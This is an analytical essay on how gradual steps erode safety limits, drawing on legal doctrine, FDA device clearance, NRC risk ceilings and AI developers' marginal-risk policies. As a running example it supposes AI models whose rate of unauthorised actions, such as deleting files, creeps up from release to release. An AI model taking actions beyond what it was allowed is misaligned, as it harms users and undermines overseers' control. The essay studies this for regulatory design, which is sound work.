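The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes discussed the complaint that legal lines are arbitrary in an 1899 article, "Law in Science and Science in Law". He noticed that beginners ask where a lawyer will draw the line between two things that shade into each other, while experienced advocates attack a proposed line by describing cases very close to it on either side. Holmes replied that lawyers have to class any conduct as either lawful or unlawful, with no degrees in between, so the distinction will look arbitrary whenever a court applies it to two acts that are nearly the same.

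Holmes returned to the subject in his dissent in the US Supreme Court case *Louisville Gas & Electric Company v. Coleman* (1928). Kentucky taxed the recording of mortgages at 20 cents per $100 but exempted loans due within five years. The company had issued $18,805,000 of 30-year bonds, so it had to pay $37,610. It sued and won by five votes to four. Justice George Sutherland, writing for the majority, pointed out that a taxed loan might differ from an exempt one only in being payable in 60 months instead of 59.

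Holmes argued in dissent that night clearly differs from day, and childhood from maturity, so someone has to fix a point between them, though that point could nearly always be moved a little. Since no calculation can place it exactly, he thought judges should accept the legislature's choice unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark". Justice Louis Brandeis, who also dissented, listed similar lines that the Court had already upheld. One law required mines to provide a washroom only if at least 20 employees asked for one.

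Holmes's argument defends a 10% limit for the invented AI models against the objection that model 11 is barely worse than model 10. It doesn't show that 10% is a sensible limit, because that depends on how much harm the models do. Holmes was also deferring to an elected legislature, and a company that sets its own limit and can change it has a weaker claim to that deference.

Sutherland had another objection, which Holmes did not really answer. Sutherland accepted that Kentucky could charge less for shorter loans, but not that it could tax one borrower in full and the next not at all. If Kentucky had charged 4 cents per $100 for each year of a loan, up to five years, the tax would have been about 19.7 cents on a 59-month loan and 20 cents on a 60-month loan. There would still have been a line at 60 months, but hardly anyone would have had a reason to argue about it.

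### Rules, standards and abrupt consequences

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A rule attaches a definite result to particular facts. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) gives the example of a 65 mile per hour speed limit, under which anyone who drives faster has broken the law, whatever the circumstances. A standard states a general aim and leaves someone to judge whether a person has met it. Montana's *Speed restrictions* (Montana Code Annotated, 1997) required people to drive no faster than was "reasonable and proper", given the traffic, their brakes, the road surface and the view ahead.

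Both forms have familiar weaknesses, which *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (Kolber, 2016) also illustrates with driving. Under a limit of 60, police can fine someone for driving safely at 65 on an empty road but not for driving dangerously at 59 on a crowded, icy one. A ban on driving at an "unsafe speed" avoids both mistakes, but it is harder to apply and gives police more room for bias. *Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) adds that rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more for people to interpret and for courts to apply. Legislators settle what a rule means before people act, whereas courts settle what a standard means afterwards.

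That delay mattered in Montana. Rudy Stanko was stopped for driving at 85 miles per hour on a lonely road, according to 930 KMPT's *Farewell to the Man Who Gave Montana a Speed Limit*, and took his case to the state's Supreme Court. In December 1998, the court ruled in his favour by four votes to three. Deseret News' *Montana's Speed Law Too Vague, Court Says* (1998) explains that the law failed to give drivers fair warning of what speed would get them a ticket. A week later, in another driver's case, state lawyers argued that anyone driving faster than 100 should know that it is illegal. The Montana Supreme Court (1998) said it did not need to decide this, because it had already struck down the speed standard. The state adopted numerical limits the following year.

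Kolber mainly objects to what happens once someone crosses a line, whether a rule or a standard defines it. He calls a law smooth if a gradual change in conduct leads to a gradual change in the consequences, and bumpy if the change in conduct makes no difference up to a point and then alters the consequences all at once. In Arkansas, someone who sells illegal drugs within 1,000 feet of a school may face ten extra years in prison, while someone who sells them 1,001 feet away would not. A flat $100 fine for speeding is also bumpy, but a fine of $10 for each mile per hour over the limit is much smoother.

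A badly placed line does more damage when the law is "bumpy", meaning that a small difference in conduct can make a large difference to the legal outcome. In *Line Drawing in the Dark* (2021), Kolber compares jurors to people who must say where "tall" begins in a row of 100 women, without knowing whether the purpose is to reach a high shelf or to play professional basketball. American jurors often have to decide whether a reckless killing was manslaughter or murder without knowing the sentence for either. If they place the line slightly wrong, someone may spend many more years in prison.

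A smooth penalty could help with a series of AI models. A ban on models whose rate of unauthorised actions exceeds 10% gives a developer no reason to reduce that rate from 9% to 2%, whereas a charge for each percentage point does. A charge can also correct a developer's incentives. The developer that bore only a fifth of the harm it caused went on to step 50, although stopping at step 10 would have been best for everyone. If a regulator had charged it for the other four-fifths of the harm from each step, it would have stopped at step 10 without a ban.

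But the regulator would have to measure that harm, and a charge is little use against a disaster that no company could pay for. Kolber accepts that bumpy laws may be cheaper to run, limit officials' discretion and give clearer notice. *Disorder and Discontinuity in Law and Morality* (2021) raises a more basic difficulty. To give a case 60% of the usual treatment, a court must be able to say that it lies 60% of the way along the scale, and in-between cases generally can't be ranked like that. The same problem arises with models that misbehave in different ways.

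### Why people let small changes through

A line is of little use if nobody defends it, and *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, by the legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2003), examines why people often don't. He defines a slippery slope as a situation where decision A, which you might find appealing, makes it materially more likely that other people will bring about decision B, which you oppose. Critics of slippery slope arguments usually answer that we can accept A and draw the line before B. Volokh thinks they should ask whether other voters, legislators and judges are likely to draw it there, rather than whether it can be drawn.

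One of Volokh's mechanisms is small-change tolerance. Suppose a legislator proposes a ban on .50-calibre rifles. Few people own one, and nobody expects the ban to have much effect on crime or gun rights. Most people have little time for politics and would rather spend it on something bigger. Journalists feel the same way, and Volokh suggests it would be hard to interest them in the sixth or seventh step in a sequence. Voters who haven't looked into a proposal tend to go along with politicians, newspapers or campaign groups they usually trust. People with mild objections may also keep quiet because they don't want to seem extremist or petty, and legislators give up small points to win larger ones.

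People can behave this way without being confused about vague words. Suppose that examining a proposal properly would take a voter two hours, and that each proposal matters to them about as much as one hour of their time, so they never examine any. After 20 proposals they have lost the equivalent of 20 hours, although two hours spent on the whole series might have shown them where it was going. A journalist or regulator with a long list of AI releases to examine faces the same temptation to skip each one.

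Precedent can extend in the same way. A legal test usually leaves judges some room in unclear cases, and busy colleagues rarely fight over a decision that goes only slightly further than the last. Volokh describes a later judge who finds that courts have imposed liability in four similar situations, A, B, C and D, and quickly concludes that there is liability for everything in between. If the fourth decision had been about something very different, the judge would probably have been more sceptical of it. Judges also like to present their decisions as applications of existing law, so they may not notice that they have widened it. Courts can therefore get from A to D even if none would have gone there directly.

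Small steps don't always meet less resistance. Volokh points out that if opponents will fight any tax increase, a government might find it easier to raise the rate from 20% to 40% at once than to have ten fights over two-point increases. He calls small-change tolerance plausible but far from certain. He relies mostly on hypothetical examples, so he shows how a slide could happen but not how often one does.

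In some of his other mechanisms, the first step changes who has power over the next. Suppose half of a state's voters own guns and 80% of them oppose a handgun ban, while only 25% of the other half oppose it. The ban fails, with 52.5% against. The state then introduces costly training for new buyers, and over the years the share of voters who own guns falls to 40%. Opposition is now 47%, so the ban passes, although neither group has changed its views. A voter who cared only about preventing a handgun ban would have had a good reason to oppose even a mild training requirement.

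### Where slopes stop

Rizzo and Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, describe what they call "sorites with precedent". They place cases on a scale from 1, the clearest case for some action, to 0, the clearest case against it. Judges treat two cases as similar if they differ by less than 0.1. A court takes the action in a case at 0.95, then in a case at 0.90 because the two are similar. It does the same at 0.85 and 0.80, and eventually at 0.10, where it clearly should not.

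The mistake is to assume that similarity carries over from one pair to the next. An orange is like a banana, and a banana is like a cigar, but an orange is not much like a cigar. A court that compared every new case with the original one would stop after 0.90, because 0.85 is 0.1 away from 0.95. The slide can also run the other way, as in the heap paradox, if the court starts with cases where it clearly should do nothing.

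Rizzo and Whitman think that vague terms make such slides more likely, and that politicians sometimes choose vague terms to avoid a hard decision. Precise terms can also cause trouble if nobody has the information to apply them. Economists can define an "efficient" level of care exactly, but a judge who lacks the data to calculate it will probably copy the last court's answer. A developer with an exact limit on expected harm, but no good estimate of the harm, may likewise copy its last release decision.

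Sceptics reply that many feared slopes have a stopping place. Volokh acknowledges that societies accept police forces even though some police forces have helped to create police states. A stopping place is easier to defend when there is a reason for it. In the abortion debate, some people propose the development of a functioning cerebral cortex as a limit because they associate that part of the brain with the capacities of a person. Their theory gives them an answer to "why not a week later?" that someone who simply picked a week would lack.

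An arbitrary line can also last, but people who lose an argument about how to apply it can start arguing about where it should be. Rizzo and Whitman discuss a rule against executing anyone with an IQ of 70 or below. A prosecutor might ask why the limit shouldn't be 69. Florida's limit was instead challenged by a death row prisoner, Freddie Lee Hall, who had scored 71 and so was barred by state law from presenting further evidence of intellectual disability. In 2014, the US Supreme Court ruled that Florida could not use such a strict cut-off, because IQ tests have a margin of error. That is a better reason for changing the rule than the closeness of 71 to 70, so the case is a weak example of a slippery slope.

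One way to protect a line is to make it hard to change. Rizzo and Whitman's example is the US voting age of 18, which is in the Constitution. Even if most people wanted to raise it by a month, they would need a constitutional amendment. But the Constitution only prevents states from setting a higher age. A lower one is allowed, and Takoma Park, Maryland, has let 16-year-olds vote in local elections since 2013.

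### How the law adds the pieces together

Lines like these apply to one case at a time. In several areas of law, courts can also judge a series of acts as a whole, even if each act would pass by itself.

**Composite acts.** The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed its articles on state responsibility in 2001. Under Article 15, a state can breach an international obligation through a series of acts or omissions that are wrongful when taken together. The breach occurs once the latest act or omission, combined with the earlier ones, is enough to constitute the wrongful act. It is then treated as covering the whole period since the first act or omission in the series. The commission's examples include apartheid and systematic racial discrimination.

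An arbitration tribunal reasoned similarly in the case of the German company Siemens, which had won a contract in 1998 to build an immigration and identity-card system for Argentina. Argentine officials stopped parts of the project in 2000, reopened negotiations and terminated the contract by decree in 2001. The tribunal ruled in 2007 that Argentina had expropriated the investment. It compared the last step in a creeping expropriation to the straw that breaks the camel's back, and added that the earlier steps are part of the process even if they had no perceptible effect.

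**Project splitting.** A 1985 European directive required governments to assess projects likely to have significant effects on the environment. For some kinds of project, each country could set a threshold below which developers did not need an assessment. Ireland set its thresholds by area, at 70 hectares for new forests and 50 hectares for peat extraction. The European Commission challenged Ireland in the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled against Ireland in *Commission v Ireland* (1999).

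Ireland did not deny that it had never required an assessment of a peat project, although small-scale mechanised digging was steadily destroying bogs of conservation value. Neighbouring landowners could also each plant a forest just under the limit, even without coordinating. Ten forests of 69 hectares would have covered 690 hectares without an assessment. The court held that governments must consider the nature and location of projects as well as their size, and must take account of their cumulative effect, so that nobody can avoid the directive by splitting up a project.

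**Cumulative harassment.** Abner Morgan, a Black electrician at the American railway company Amtrak, complained of years of racist jokes, slurs and unfair discipline. Federal law gave him 300 days from an unlawful employment practice to file a charge, and many of the incidents were older than that when he filed in 1995. In *National Railroad Passenger Corp. v. Morgan* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that a dismissal or a refused promotion is complete on the day it happens, so an employee has 300 days from that day to file a charge. But the Court held that a hostile work environment builds up through repeated acts, each of which may be too minor to justify a lawsuit, so an employee can rely on the whole series if at least one contributing act took place in the 300 days before filing.

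The Court gave the example of harassment on days 1 to 100 and again on day 401. A court can treat it all as one hostile environment despite the gap, unless the later act is unrelated to the earlier ones or the employer did something in between that ended the original hostility. In Morgan's case, the lower court had looked at whether the incidents were of the same type, how often they happened and whether the same managers were responsible.

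American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. A bank must add together a customer's transactions on the same day if it knows about them, but a customer could still avoid a report by using several banks or waiting until the next day. In 1986, Congress made it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report, a practice known as structuring.

Two years later, Waldemar Ratzlaf took $100,000 in cash to a Nevada casino to pay part of a gambling debt. When the staff told him they would have to report it, he went from bank to bank instead, buying a cheque for less than $10,000 at each. A jury convicted him of structuring, but the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 1994 because prosecutors had not proved that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later the same year, but prosecutors still have to prove that a customer meant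 to avoid the report.

### What it takes to judge a series

These doctrines differ most in what makes separate acts part of one series.

| Doctrine | What joins the acts | Must someone intend to split them? | Who judges the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite acts | An obligation that concerns the acts as a whole | No | An international court or tribunal, if it has jurisdiction |
| Project splitting | Their combined effect on the environment | No | National authorities and courts, and the EU's Court of Justice |
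| Hostile work environment | Their type, their frequency and the people responsible | No | A judge or jury |
| Structuring | The purpose of avoiding a report | Yes | A judge or jury |

Someone has to keep a record of the acts, including those too small to matter alone. This is hard when a threshold also decides what people must report. If Irish officials examined only peat projects above 50 hectares, they would know least about the smaller projects they didn't examine. American banks partly avoid this problem because they must also report suspicious activity at lower amounts, such as a string of deposits just under $10,000. For AI models, system cards provide some of the record, but nobody can add up the results if a developer changes its tests between releases.

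A rule for joining the acts together can be too narrow or too broad. Suppose a regulator treats all of a developer's releases within 12 months as a single change, and allows the rate of unauthorised actions to rise by no more than five percentage points in that time. A developer that starts at 1% can reach 6% after one year, 11% after two, 16% after three and 21% after four without breaking the rule. The regulator could prevent this by measuring the rise from the first model. But if it also grouped unrelated products together, it might blame a harmless photo-sorting program for what the developer's other models had done.

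Someone also needs the authority to act on the steps as a whole. Iran's uranium enrichment was thoroughly documented, and nobody doubted that its steps belonged together, but the governments that objected could not agree on a response. No court could order the United States to return Spain's forts in Florida. A regulator that can only approve or reject the latest model has little more power over the whole series, because by then customers may already depend on the earlier models.

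Adding acts together makes the law less certain. In *Morgan*, four justices would have limited compensation to harassment within the 300 days, partly because employers need to know when old incidents can no longer be used against them. The majority answered that employers could still object if an employee's unreasonable delay made the case harder to defend. Under Article 15, a state may not be able to tell which act will complete the breach, and once it commits that act, the breach also covers earlier conduct that seemed lawful at the time.

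Structuring law gives people better notice in one respect, since anyone who deliberately stays under a limit must know it exists. Even so, it caught many people who had no other crime to hide. The US tax authority seized money from small businesses that made frequent deposits of less than $10,000, and in 2017 a Treasury inspector general reported that the money had come from legal sources in about nine out of ten sampled cases. In 2019, Congress restricted these seizures to money that came from an illegal source or that someone had structured to conceal another crime.

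A doctrine based on combined effects can be hard on whoever comes last. The owner of the tenth Irish forest might have to pay for an assessment that the other nine avoided, although all ten forests are the same size. A regulator of AI models could reduce this unfairness by announcing in advance when it will start to consider the total. If it said that any rise of more than five points since model 1 would lead to a full review, the developer would know from the start that model 7 would need one. The developer might well complain that model 7 is barely worse than model 6, and the regulator could give Holmes's answer.

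## What happens when each new version is judged against the last?

Since 1976, most of the medical devices that US regulators review before sale have reached patients because they resembled an older device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies a relative test, asking whether the new device is as safe and effective as the old one, which may itself have passed by resembling an even older device.

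### Clearance by resemblance

The 510(k) route is named after a section of US food and drug law. A manufacturer picks a device that is already legally on the market, known as the predicate, and argues that its own device is "substantially equivalent". The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technological features differ, the manufacturer must also show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no new kinds of safety question.

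The stricter alternative is premarket approval, in which the FDA assesses a device on its own merits. This is the only route that requires clinical data. Congress meant high-risk devices to take it, but temporarily let existing types use 510(k). In 1990, it told the FDA to set a timetable for ending the exception. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) reports that 19 high-risk types could still use 510(k) in December 2012, including the hip implant in which a metal ball turns inside a metal cup.

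Clearance therefore means the FDA considers a device no worse than its predicate. The predicate may have been cleared the same way, and so on back to devices sold before 1976, many of which nobody had ever assessed. This would be like checking premise 2 of the argument from small steps (no model is much worse than the one before) without establishing premise 1 (the first model is acceptable).

### The ancestors of one hip

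The FDA cleared the ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip made by DePuy, in July 2008 without a clinical study. Two months later, Australia's joint replacement registry reported that surgeons were redoing an unusually large share of these operations. DePuy withdrew the implant in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand". In 2010, the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of the operations had to be redone within five years, more than four times the figure for all hip replacements combined. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide that year, by which time about 93,000 people had received an ASR hip.

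Ardaugh and colleagues used FDA records to trace the implant's ancestry back more than five decades and found 95 devices, including 52 cup components and 15 ball heads and sleeves. These devices form a family tree, so there are far fewer than 95 generations. The tree has so many branches partly because a manufacturer can claim equivalence to parts of several earlier devices. A cup that resembles one successful cup and a ball that resembles another successful ball may still wear badly against each other.

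Even after a voluntary recall, a manufacturer can use a medical device as a predicate (the earlier device that a new one is compared with) unless the FDA has formally taken it off the market or a court has found it adulterated or misbranded.

A chain of comparisons can hide a gradual decline. Suppose reviewers can't detect when the failure rate rises by less than a twentieth of its current value. If the first hip implant fails in 3% of patients, the version 29 generations later could fail in 12%, even though every version passed the test. The ASR's failure rate probably didn't build up gradually, though. Its cup was unusually shallow, which made it more likely to wear at the edge, so one bad design change may explain most of the failures. If so, the case shows that a comparison on paper can miss large changes as well as small ones.

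### Should the FDA have scrapped the test?

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, to review the 510(k) route. In July 2011, the Institute's committee recommended replacing it. The committee reasoned that a test of similarity to earlier devices cannot be turned into a test of safety and effectiveness, however carefully officials apply it, especially when the oldest predicates never had to pass such a test. It did not claim that the devices on the market were generally unsafe. The FDA replied that it was open to improving the route but did not think it should be replaced.

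The main argument for keeping it is practical. The FDA clears thousands of devices a year this way, many of them slightly altered versions of familiar products. A clinical trial for every new catheter coating would be expensive and would delay improvements that help patients. A relative test also makes good use of experience. If surgeons have used a type of screw safely for 30 years, that is strong evidence that a nearly identical screw is safe.

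Both sides have cited recalls. The legal scholar Ralph Hall found that fewer than 1% of devices cleared between 2005 and 2009 later had the most serious kind of recall. Diana Zuckerman and colleagues counted 113 such recalls in the same years and found that 71% were of devices cleared through 510(k). These findings are compatible, because far more devices go through 510(k) than through premarket approval, but they are little evidence of whether defects pass down the chain. A 2023 study in the medical journal *JAMA* came closer to testing that. It found that devices whose predicates had undergone the most serious kind of recall were about six times as likely to undergo one themselves, though some of the difference may arise because certain types of device are risky whoever makes them.

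Rita Redberg, one of the three researchers who traced the ASR's ancestry, wanted high-risk devices to go through both premarket approval and randomised trials. She pointed out that premarket approval doesn't always involve such trials (UCSF, 2013).

The FDA has since fixed parts of the system. In May 2011, it ordered makers of metal-on-metal hips to study how patients were faring, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012). In 2016, it required premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hip replacements. Under guidance from 2014, manufacturers cannot take the intended use from one predicate and the technology from another. In draft guidance from 2023, the FDA advises them to avoid predicates with unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls.

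In 2019 the FDA went further for certain well-understood devices, letting manufacturers show that a device meets performance criteria the agency has set instead of testing it directly against a predicate. The legal standard is still substantial equivalence, but in practice these devices face an absolute threshold, so successive versions can't keep getting slightly worse until they fall below it.

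### A relative test with a ceiling

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also judges changes by how much they increase risk, but the increase it accepts depends on the total risk. Suppose the owner of a nuclear plant wants to test a backup pump every three months instead of every month, which would save money but might slightly raise the risk of an accident. The NRC's *Regulatory Guide 1.174* (2018) describes one way to justify such a change.

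The main measure is core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that would badly damage the reactor's fuel. Engineers estimate it by modelling how equipment and people could fail. The limits in the table are per million years of reactor operation.

| Increase in core damage frequency | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| More than 10 | Does not normally consider it |
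| 1 to 10 | Considers it if the plant's total is below 100 |
| Less than 1 | Considers it without a calculated total, unless there are signs that the total is well above 100 |

The limits are ten times lower for accidents that would release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby could get to safety. The NRC doesn't treat the limits as exact, and its staff examine a request more closely as the figures approach them.

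Suppose a plant has a total of 60, and its owner asks for a series of changes that each add 8. The first four bring the total to 92. The fifth would bring it to 100, so it fails, although it is no larger than the first. A rule based only on the size of each change would have allowed all five, and the next 50 as well.

An owner might try to avoid the ceiling by asking for changes that each add slightly less than 1, since these don't require a calculated total. But the NRC's guide calls for the decision process to track the cumulative effect of changes. This principle goes back at least to a draft that NRC staff discussed (NRC, 1997), which required both the increases and their cumulative effect to be small. If the records are complete, 50 changes of 0.9 count as an increase of 45.

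The guide also lets owners combine several changes in one request, so that improvements offset increases in risk. But they should not make a fairly likely accident more probable in exchange for protection against a very unlikely one, even if the total risk stays the same. A similar rule for AI would stop a developer from excusing more deleted files by pointing to better safeguards against a rare catastrophe.

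The ceiling of 100 derives from the NRC's safety goals, which are meant to keep the risk from a nuclear plant to about 0.1% of the other risks people face. The NRC chose to allow only small increases in risk and to keep plants safer than adequate protection requires, though it could have let owners remove every precaution beyond that minimum. It considered this margin prudent because its estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep turning up.

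### The decision at Davis-Besse

A well-known decision based on the guide shows why that margin matters. In 2001, the NRC was worried about cracks in the nozzles on top of certain reactors and wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. The owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio asked to wait until a refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but then agreed to let it run until 16 February.

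They reached that compromise using an earlier edition of Regulatory Guide 1.174. They estimated that the delay would add about 5 to the plant's core damage frequency, on the scale used in the table. This increase fell in the middle band, so the delay was acceptable as long as the plant's total frequency stayed below 100.

In March, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless steel lining was holding back the reactor's high-pressure water. NRC analysts later estimated that the plant's risk of core damage over the year before it shut down had been about 6 in 1,000. That is roughly a thousand times the earlier estimate, though the two figures don't measure quite the same quantity.

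The ceiling failed because the staff didn't know how close the plant was to it, not because the steps were small. They had modelled cracked nozzles but left out corrosion of the lid. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, also criticised them for using a guide meant for licence changes to decide whether a plant should shut down. A test that depends on the total is only as reliable as the estimate of that total, and AI developers have nothing like the nuclear industry's decades of data on failing pumps and valves.

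### When does a rival's model make yours less harmful?

Besides comparing a new model with its own last release, a developer can compare it with what other companies already offer. In AI policy, "marginal risk" usually refers to this second comparison. A model can only make the world more dangerous if it changes what happens. If it explains something that any library or search engine would explain just as well, withholding it protects nobody. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that people assessing openly downloadable models should make this comparison before concluding that the models are dangerous.

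This reasoning works when one source of harm replaces another, but not when the harms add up. A criminal who can get the same instructions from two models needs only one of them, so the second adds little. Critics of marginal risk give a contrasting example of a laboratory that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, and is so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The existence of another equally careless laboratory doesn't excuse the first, because each adds to the total risk.

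The example is good, but it doesn't refute the use of marginal risk when that risk is properly calculated. One such laboratory has about an 11% chance of starting a pandemic within a year. A second raises the chance to about 21%, adding ten percentage points, nearly as much as the first. An honest calculation of the second laboratory's marginal risk would be a reason to close it.

For most misbehaviour, a developer can't work out the marginal risk of a release just by comparing its model's rate with a rival's, because the risk also depends on what customers would otherwise have done. Suppose a developer releases model 12 from the invented series, which takes unauthorised actions in 12% of tasks, while a rival offers a model with a rate of 11%. If customers would otherwise have given a million tasks to the rival's model, the release causes 10,000 extra unauthorised actions. If they would otherwise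 have done the work themselves, it causes 120,000.

### What developers allow themselves

Several developers have written this kind of comparison into their safety frameworks, where it can affect how strong their safeguards have to be.

OpenAI's framework has the most explicit clause. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, establish that the adjustment did not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Critics who singled out this clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI (Fortune, 2025). In 2026, OpenAI said the framework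 was still the foundation of its approach.

The third condition is open to the reasoning behind the tolerance premise, because OpenAI could find that each of several adjustments did not meaningfully increase risk. The fourth is more useful. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's block 90%. OpenAI could lower its rate to 91% but no further. If the rival had adopted the same clause, it would have no reason to lower its own rate in response, since OpenAI's safeguards would still be better. Two companies with this clause therefore can't keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other. But a third company without the clause could release a model that blocks only 50%, and both could then lower their rates to 51%.

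Anthropic also used to have a clause of this kind. According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, mentioned loosening its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this to cases where any competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

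Under the old policy, Anthropic promised strong safeguards but could lower them if competitors did not match them. In the February 2026 version, it promises a lower level unconditionally, and stronger measures if it has a clear lead or its competitors adopt them too. Its stated reason was that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

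In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic attached procedures to arguments from marginal risk. If it judges that the industry's systems pose a high absolute risk, and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with competitors, it must publish what it knows about their models and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects and what it has done to press for regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the board, must both approve the risk report. Comparison can also make the policy's requirements stricter. When Anthropic has strong evidence that all its competitors have their catastrophic risks under control, it undertakes to match or exceed their safety for its most capable models, and to delay if necessary.

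Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote the analysis on GovAI's blog, think it was better to drop the old promise openly than to keep it and rely on the escape clause. They think the clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that the marginal increase in risk was small even when it wasn't. That temptation remains wherever a marginal comparison decides the outcome, though Anthropic now has to make the argument in public and persuade more people.

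Google's position is less definite. In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, it warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' policies, Google acknowledges in the current version, published in April 2026, that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the industry adopts them broadly. This is a fair point about theft, since a thief who can't steal one company's model may steal another's, but it could also give every company a reason to wait for the others.

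Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, one of the twelve developers' policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, included a comparison with other models in its risk threshold. In the 2025 version, a model reached the highest risk level if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of a list of catastrophic scenarios. If a rival had already released a model that enabled the same attack, an equally capable model from Meta might not cross the threshold, even though it would have done so if released first.

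### Smaller steps and more developers

Critics who reject marginal risk altogether have two further arguments, and both concern what happens when developers apply it again and again.

The first weakness is that a developer can always make its marginal risk smaller by taking smaller steps, as a challenger does in salami tactics. If it also releases models more often, it can still add as much risk in the same time. The NRC's cumulative records guard against this.

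Drift also grows with the number of developers. If ten companies each add one percentage point of risk in a month, the total rises by about ten points, although each company can truthfully describe its own contribution as small. Risk can rise faster still if developers measure their models against each other's. Suppose ten developers all start at 10% and follow the rule that no new model may be more than one point worse than the worst on the market. The first can release a model at 11%, the second can then release one at 12%, and the tenth can reach 20% in a single round. If each had to compare its model with its own predecessor, none could exceed 11% in that round.

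The critics also doubt that dividing the risk makes it acceptable. There are only three to ten leading developers, depending on who counts as leading. If their combined risk of causing a global catastrophe is far too high, a third or a tenth of that risk is probably too high as well.

One reply is that this division can greatly overstate each developer's marginal risk. Suppose three developers each have an 80% chance of building a system powerful enough to cause a global catastrophe. The first to succeed determines the outcome, and there is a 10% chance that its system is safe. The chance that at least one succeeds is 99.2%, so the chance of catastrophe is 89.3%. With only two developers, it would be 86.4%. The third developer adds less than three percentage points, far less than a third of the total.

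The arithmetic is right but not very reassuring, because each of the three developers could make the same calculation and conclude that it adds less than three points. Those contributions total under nine points, which leaves more than 80 points of risk that no developer would count as its own. When several developers could each cause the same disaster, each one's marginal risk can be tiny even though the total is enormous. The critics' simple division works better when the risks are small and independent. If each developer had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the combined chance for three would be 2.97%, and each one's marginal contribution would be almost exactly a third of that.

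An extra developer may add less risk than independent probabilities would suggest, because developers use similar technology, and if one system is safe the others may be too. But an extra developer may also push its competitors to hurry, which a calculation with fixed probabilities leaves out.

Another reply is that hardly anyone's reason for building advanced AI is that their marginal risk is small. They build it because they expect their involvement to make a good outcome more likely, for example through safety research that others adopt. The critics answer that they object to using marginal risk as an official standard, whatever motivates particular people. This seems fair, because a developer that expects to reduce the total risk should be willing to let someone measure it.

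### Adding a budget or a speed limit

A regulator could keep the comparison with the previous model and add a limit on the rate of increase, a limit on the total, or both. The table shows how far a developer starting at 1% could go under different rules if it always used its full allowance.

| Rule | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point per release, 12 releases a year | 13% | 25% | 61% |
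| 0.5 points per release, 24 releases a year | 13% | 25% | 61% |
| 3 points a year | 4% | 7% | 16% |
| 9 points in total, 12 one-point releases a year | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 points a year and 9 in total | 4% | 7% | 10% |

Halving the increase allowed per release achieves nothing if the developer releases twice as often. A yearly limit closes this loophole because it applies however many releases there are. It also gives people time to notice harm that is slow to appear, but it still lets misbehaviour rise indefinitely. A total budget prevents this, though it is really a fixed limit measured from the first model and has the difficulties of any fixed limit. Using both has an advantage over the budget alone, because the developer can't use up the whole budget before anyone has seen the effects of the first few points.

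In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes legislation that would pace the advance of the most capable models and include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors with little human involvement. Anthropic had already said it planned to produce a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Eadicicco reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep up.

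These proposals concern how fast AI becomes more capable, not how fast its conduct gets worse. A slower pace would give developers more time to find and fix misbehaviour between releases. But a developer could stay within a limit on how fast capability grows and still let the rate of unauthorised actions rise by a percentage point with each release.

None of these limits accounts for the number of developers unless the budget covers all of them. The NRC's ceiling has the same gap, because it applies to each reactor separately. A country with 100 reactors, each exactly at the guideline of 100 core damage accidents per million years, should expect about one accident a century. With 200 reactors, it should expect about one every 50 years, although every plant would still meet the guideline.

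A government could instead set a shared risk budget. Suppose it tolerates a 1% chance per year of a serious AI disaster and gives ten developers a tenth of that each. An eleventh could enter only if the others gave up part of their shares, perhaps by selling them, as companies in some countries trade permits to emit carbon dioxide. If developers could sell any unused share, they would have a reason to reduce their risk even when they were well under the limit. The government would have to decide how much of the budget existing companies deserved, and whether withdrawing an old model freed up room for a new one. It would also need risk estimates that companies couldn't easily manipulate. Even a regulator's own estimate can be badly wrong, as the NRC's was for a single reactor at Davis-Besse.

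## How have AI developers' verdicts and thresholds moved from one release to the next?

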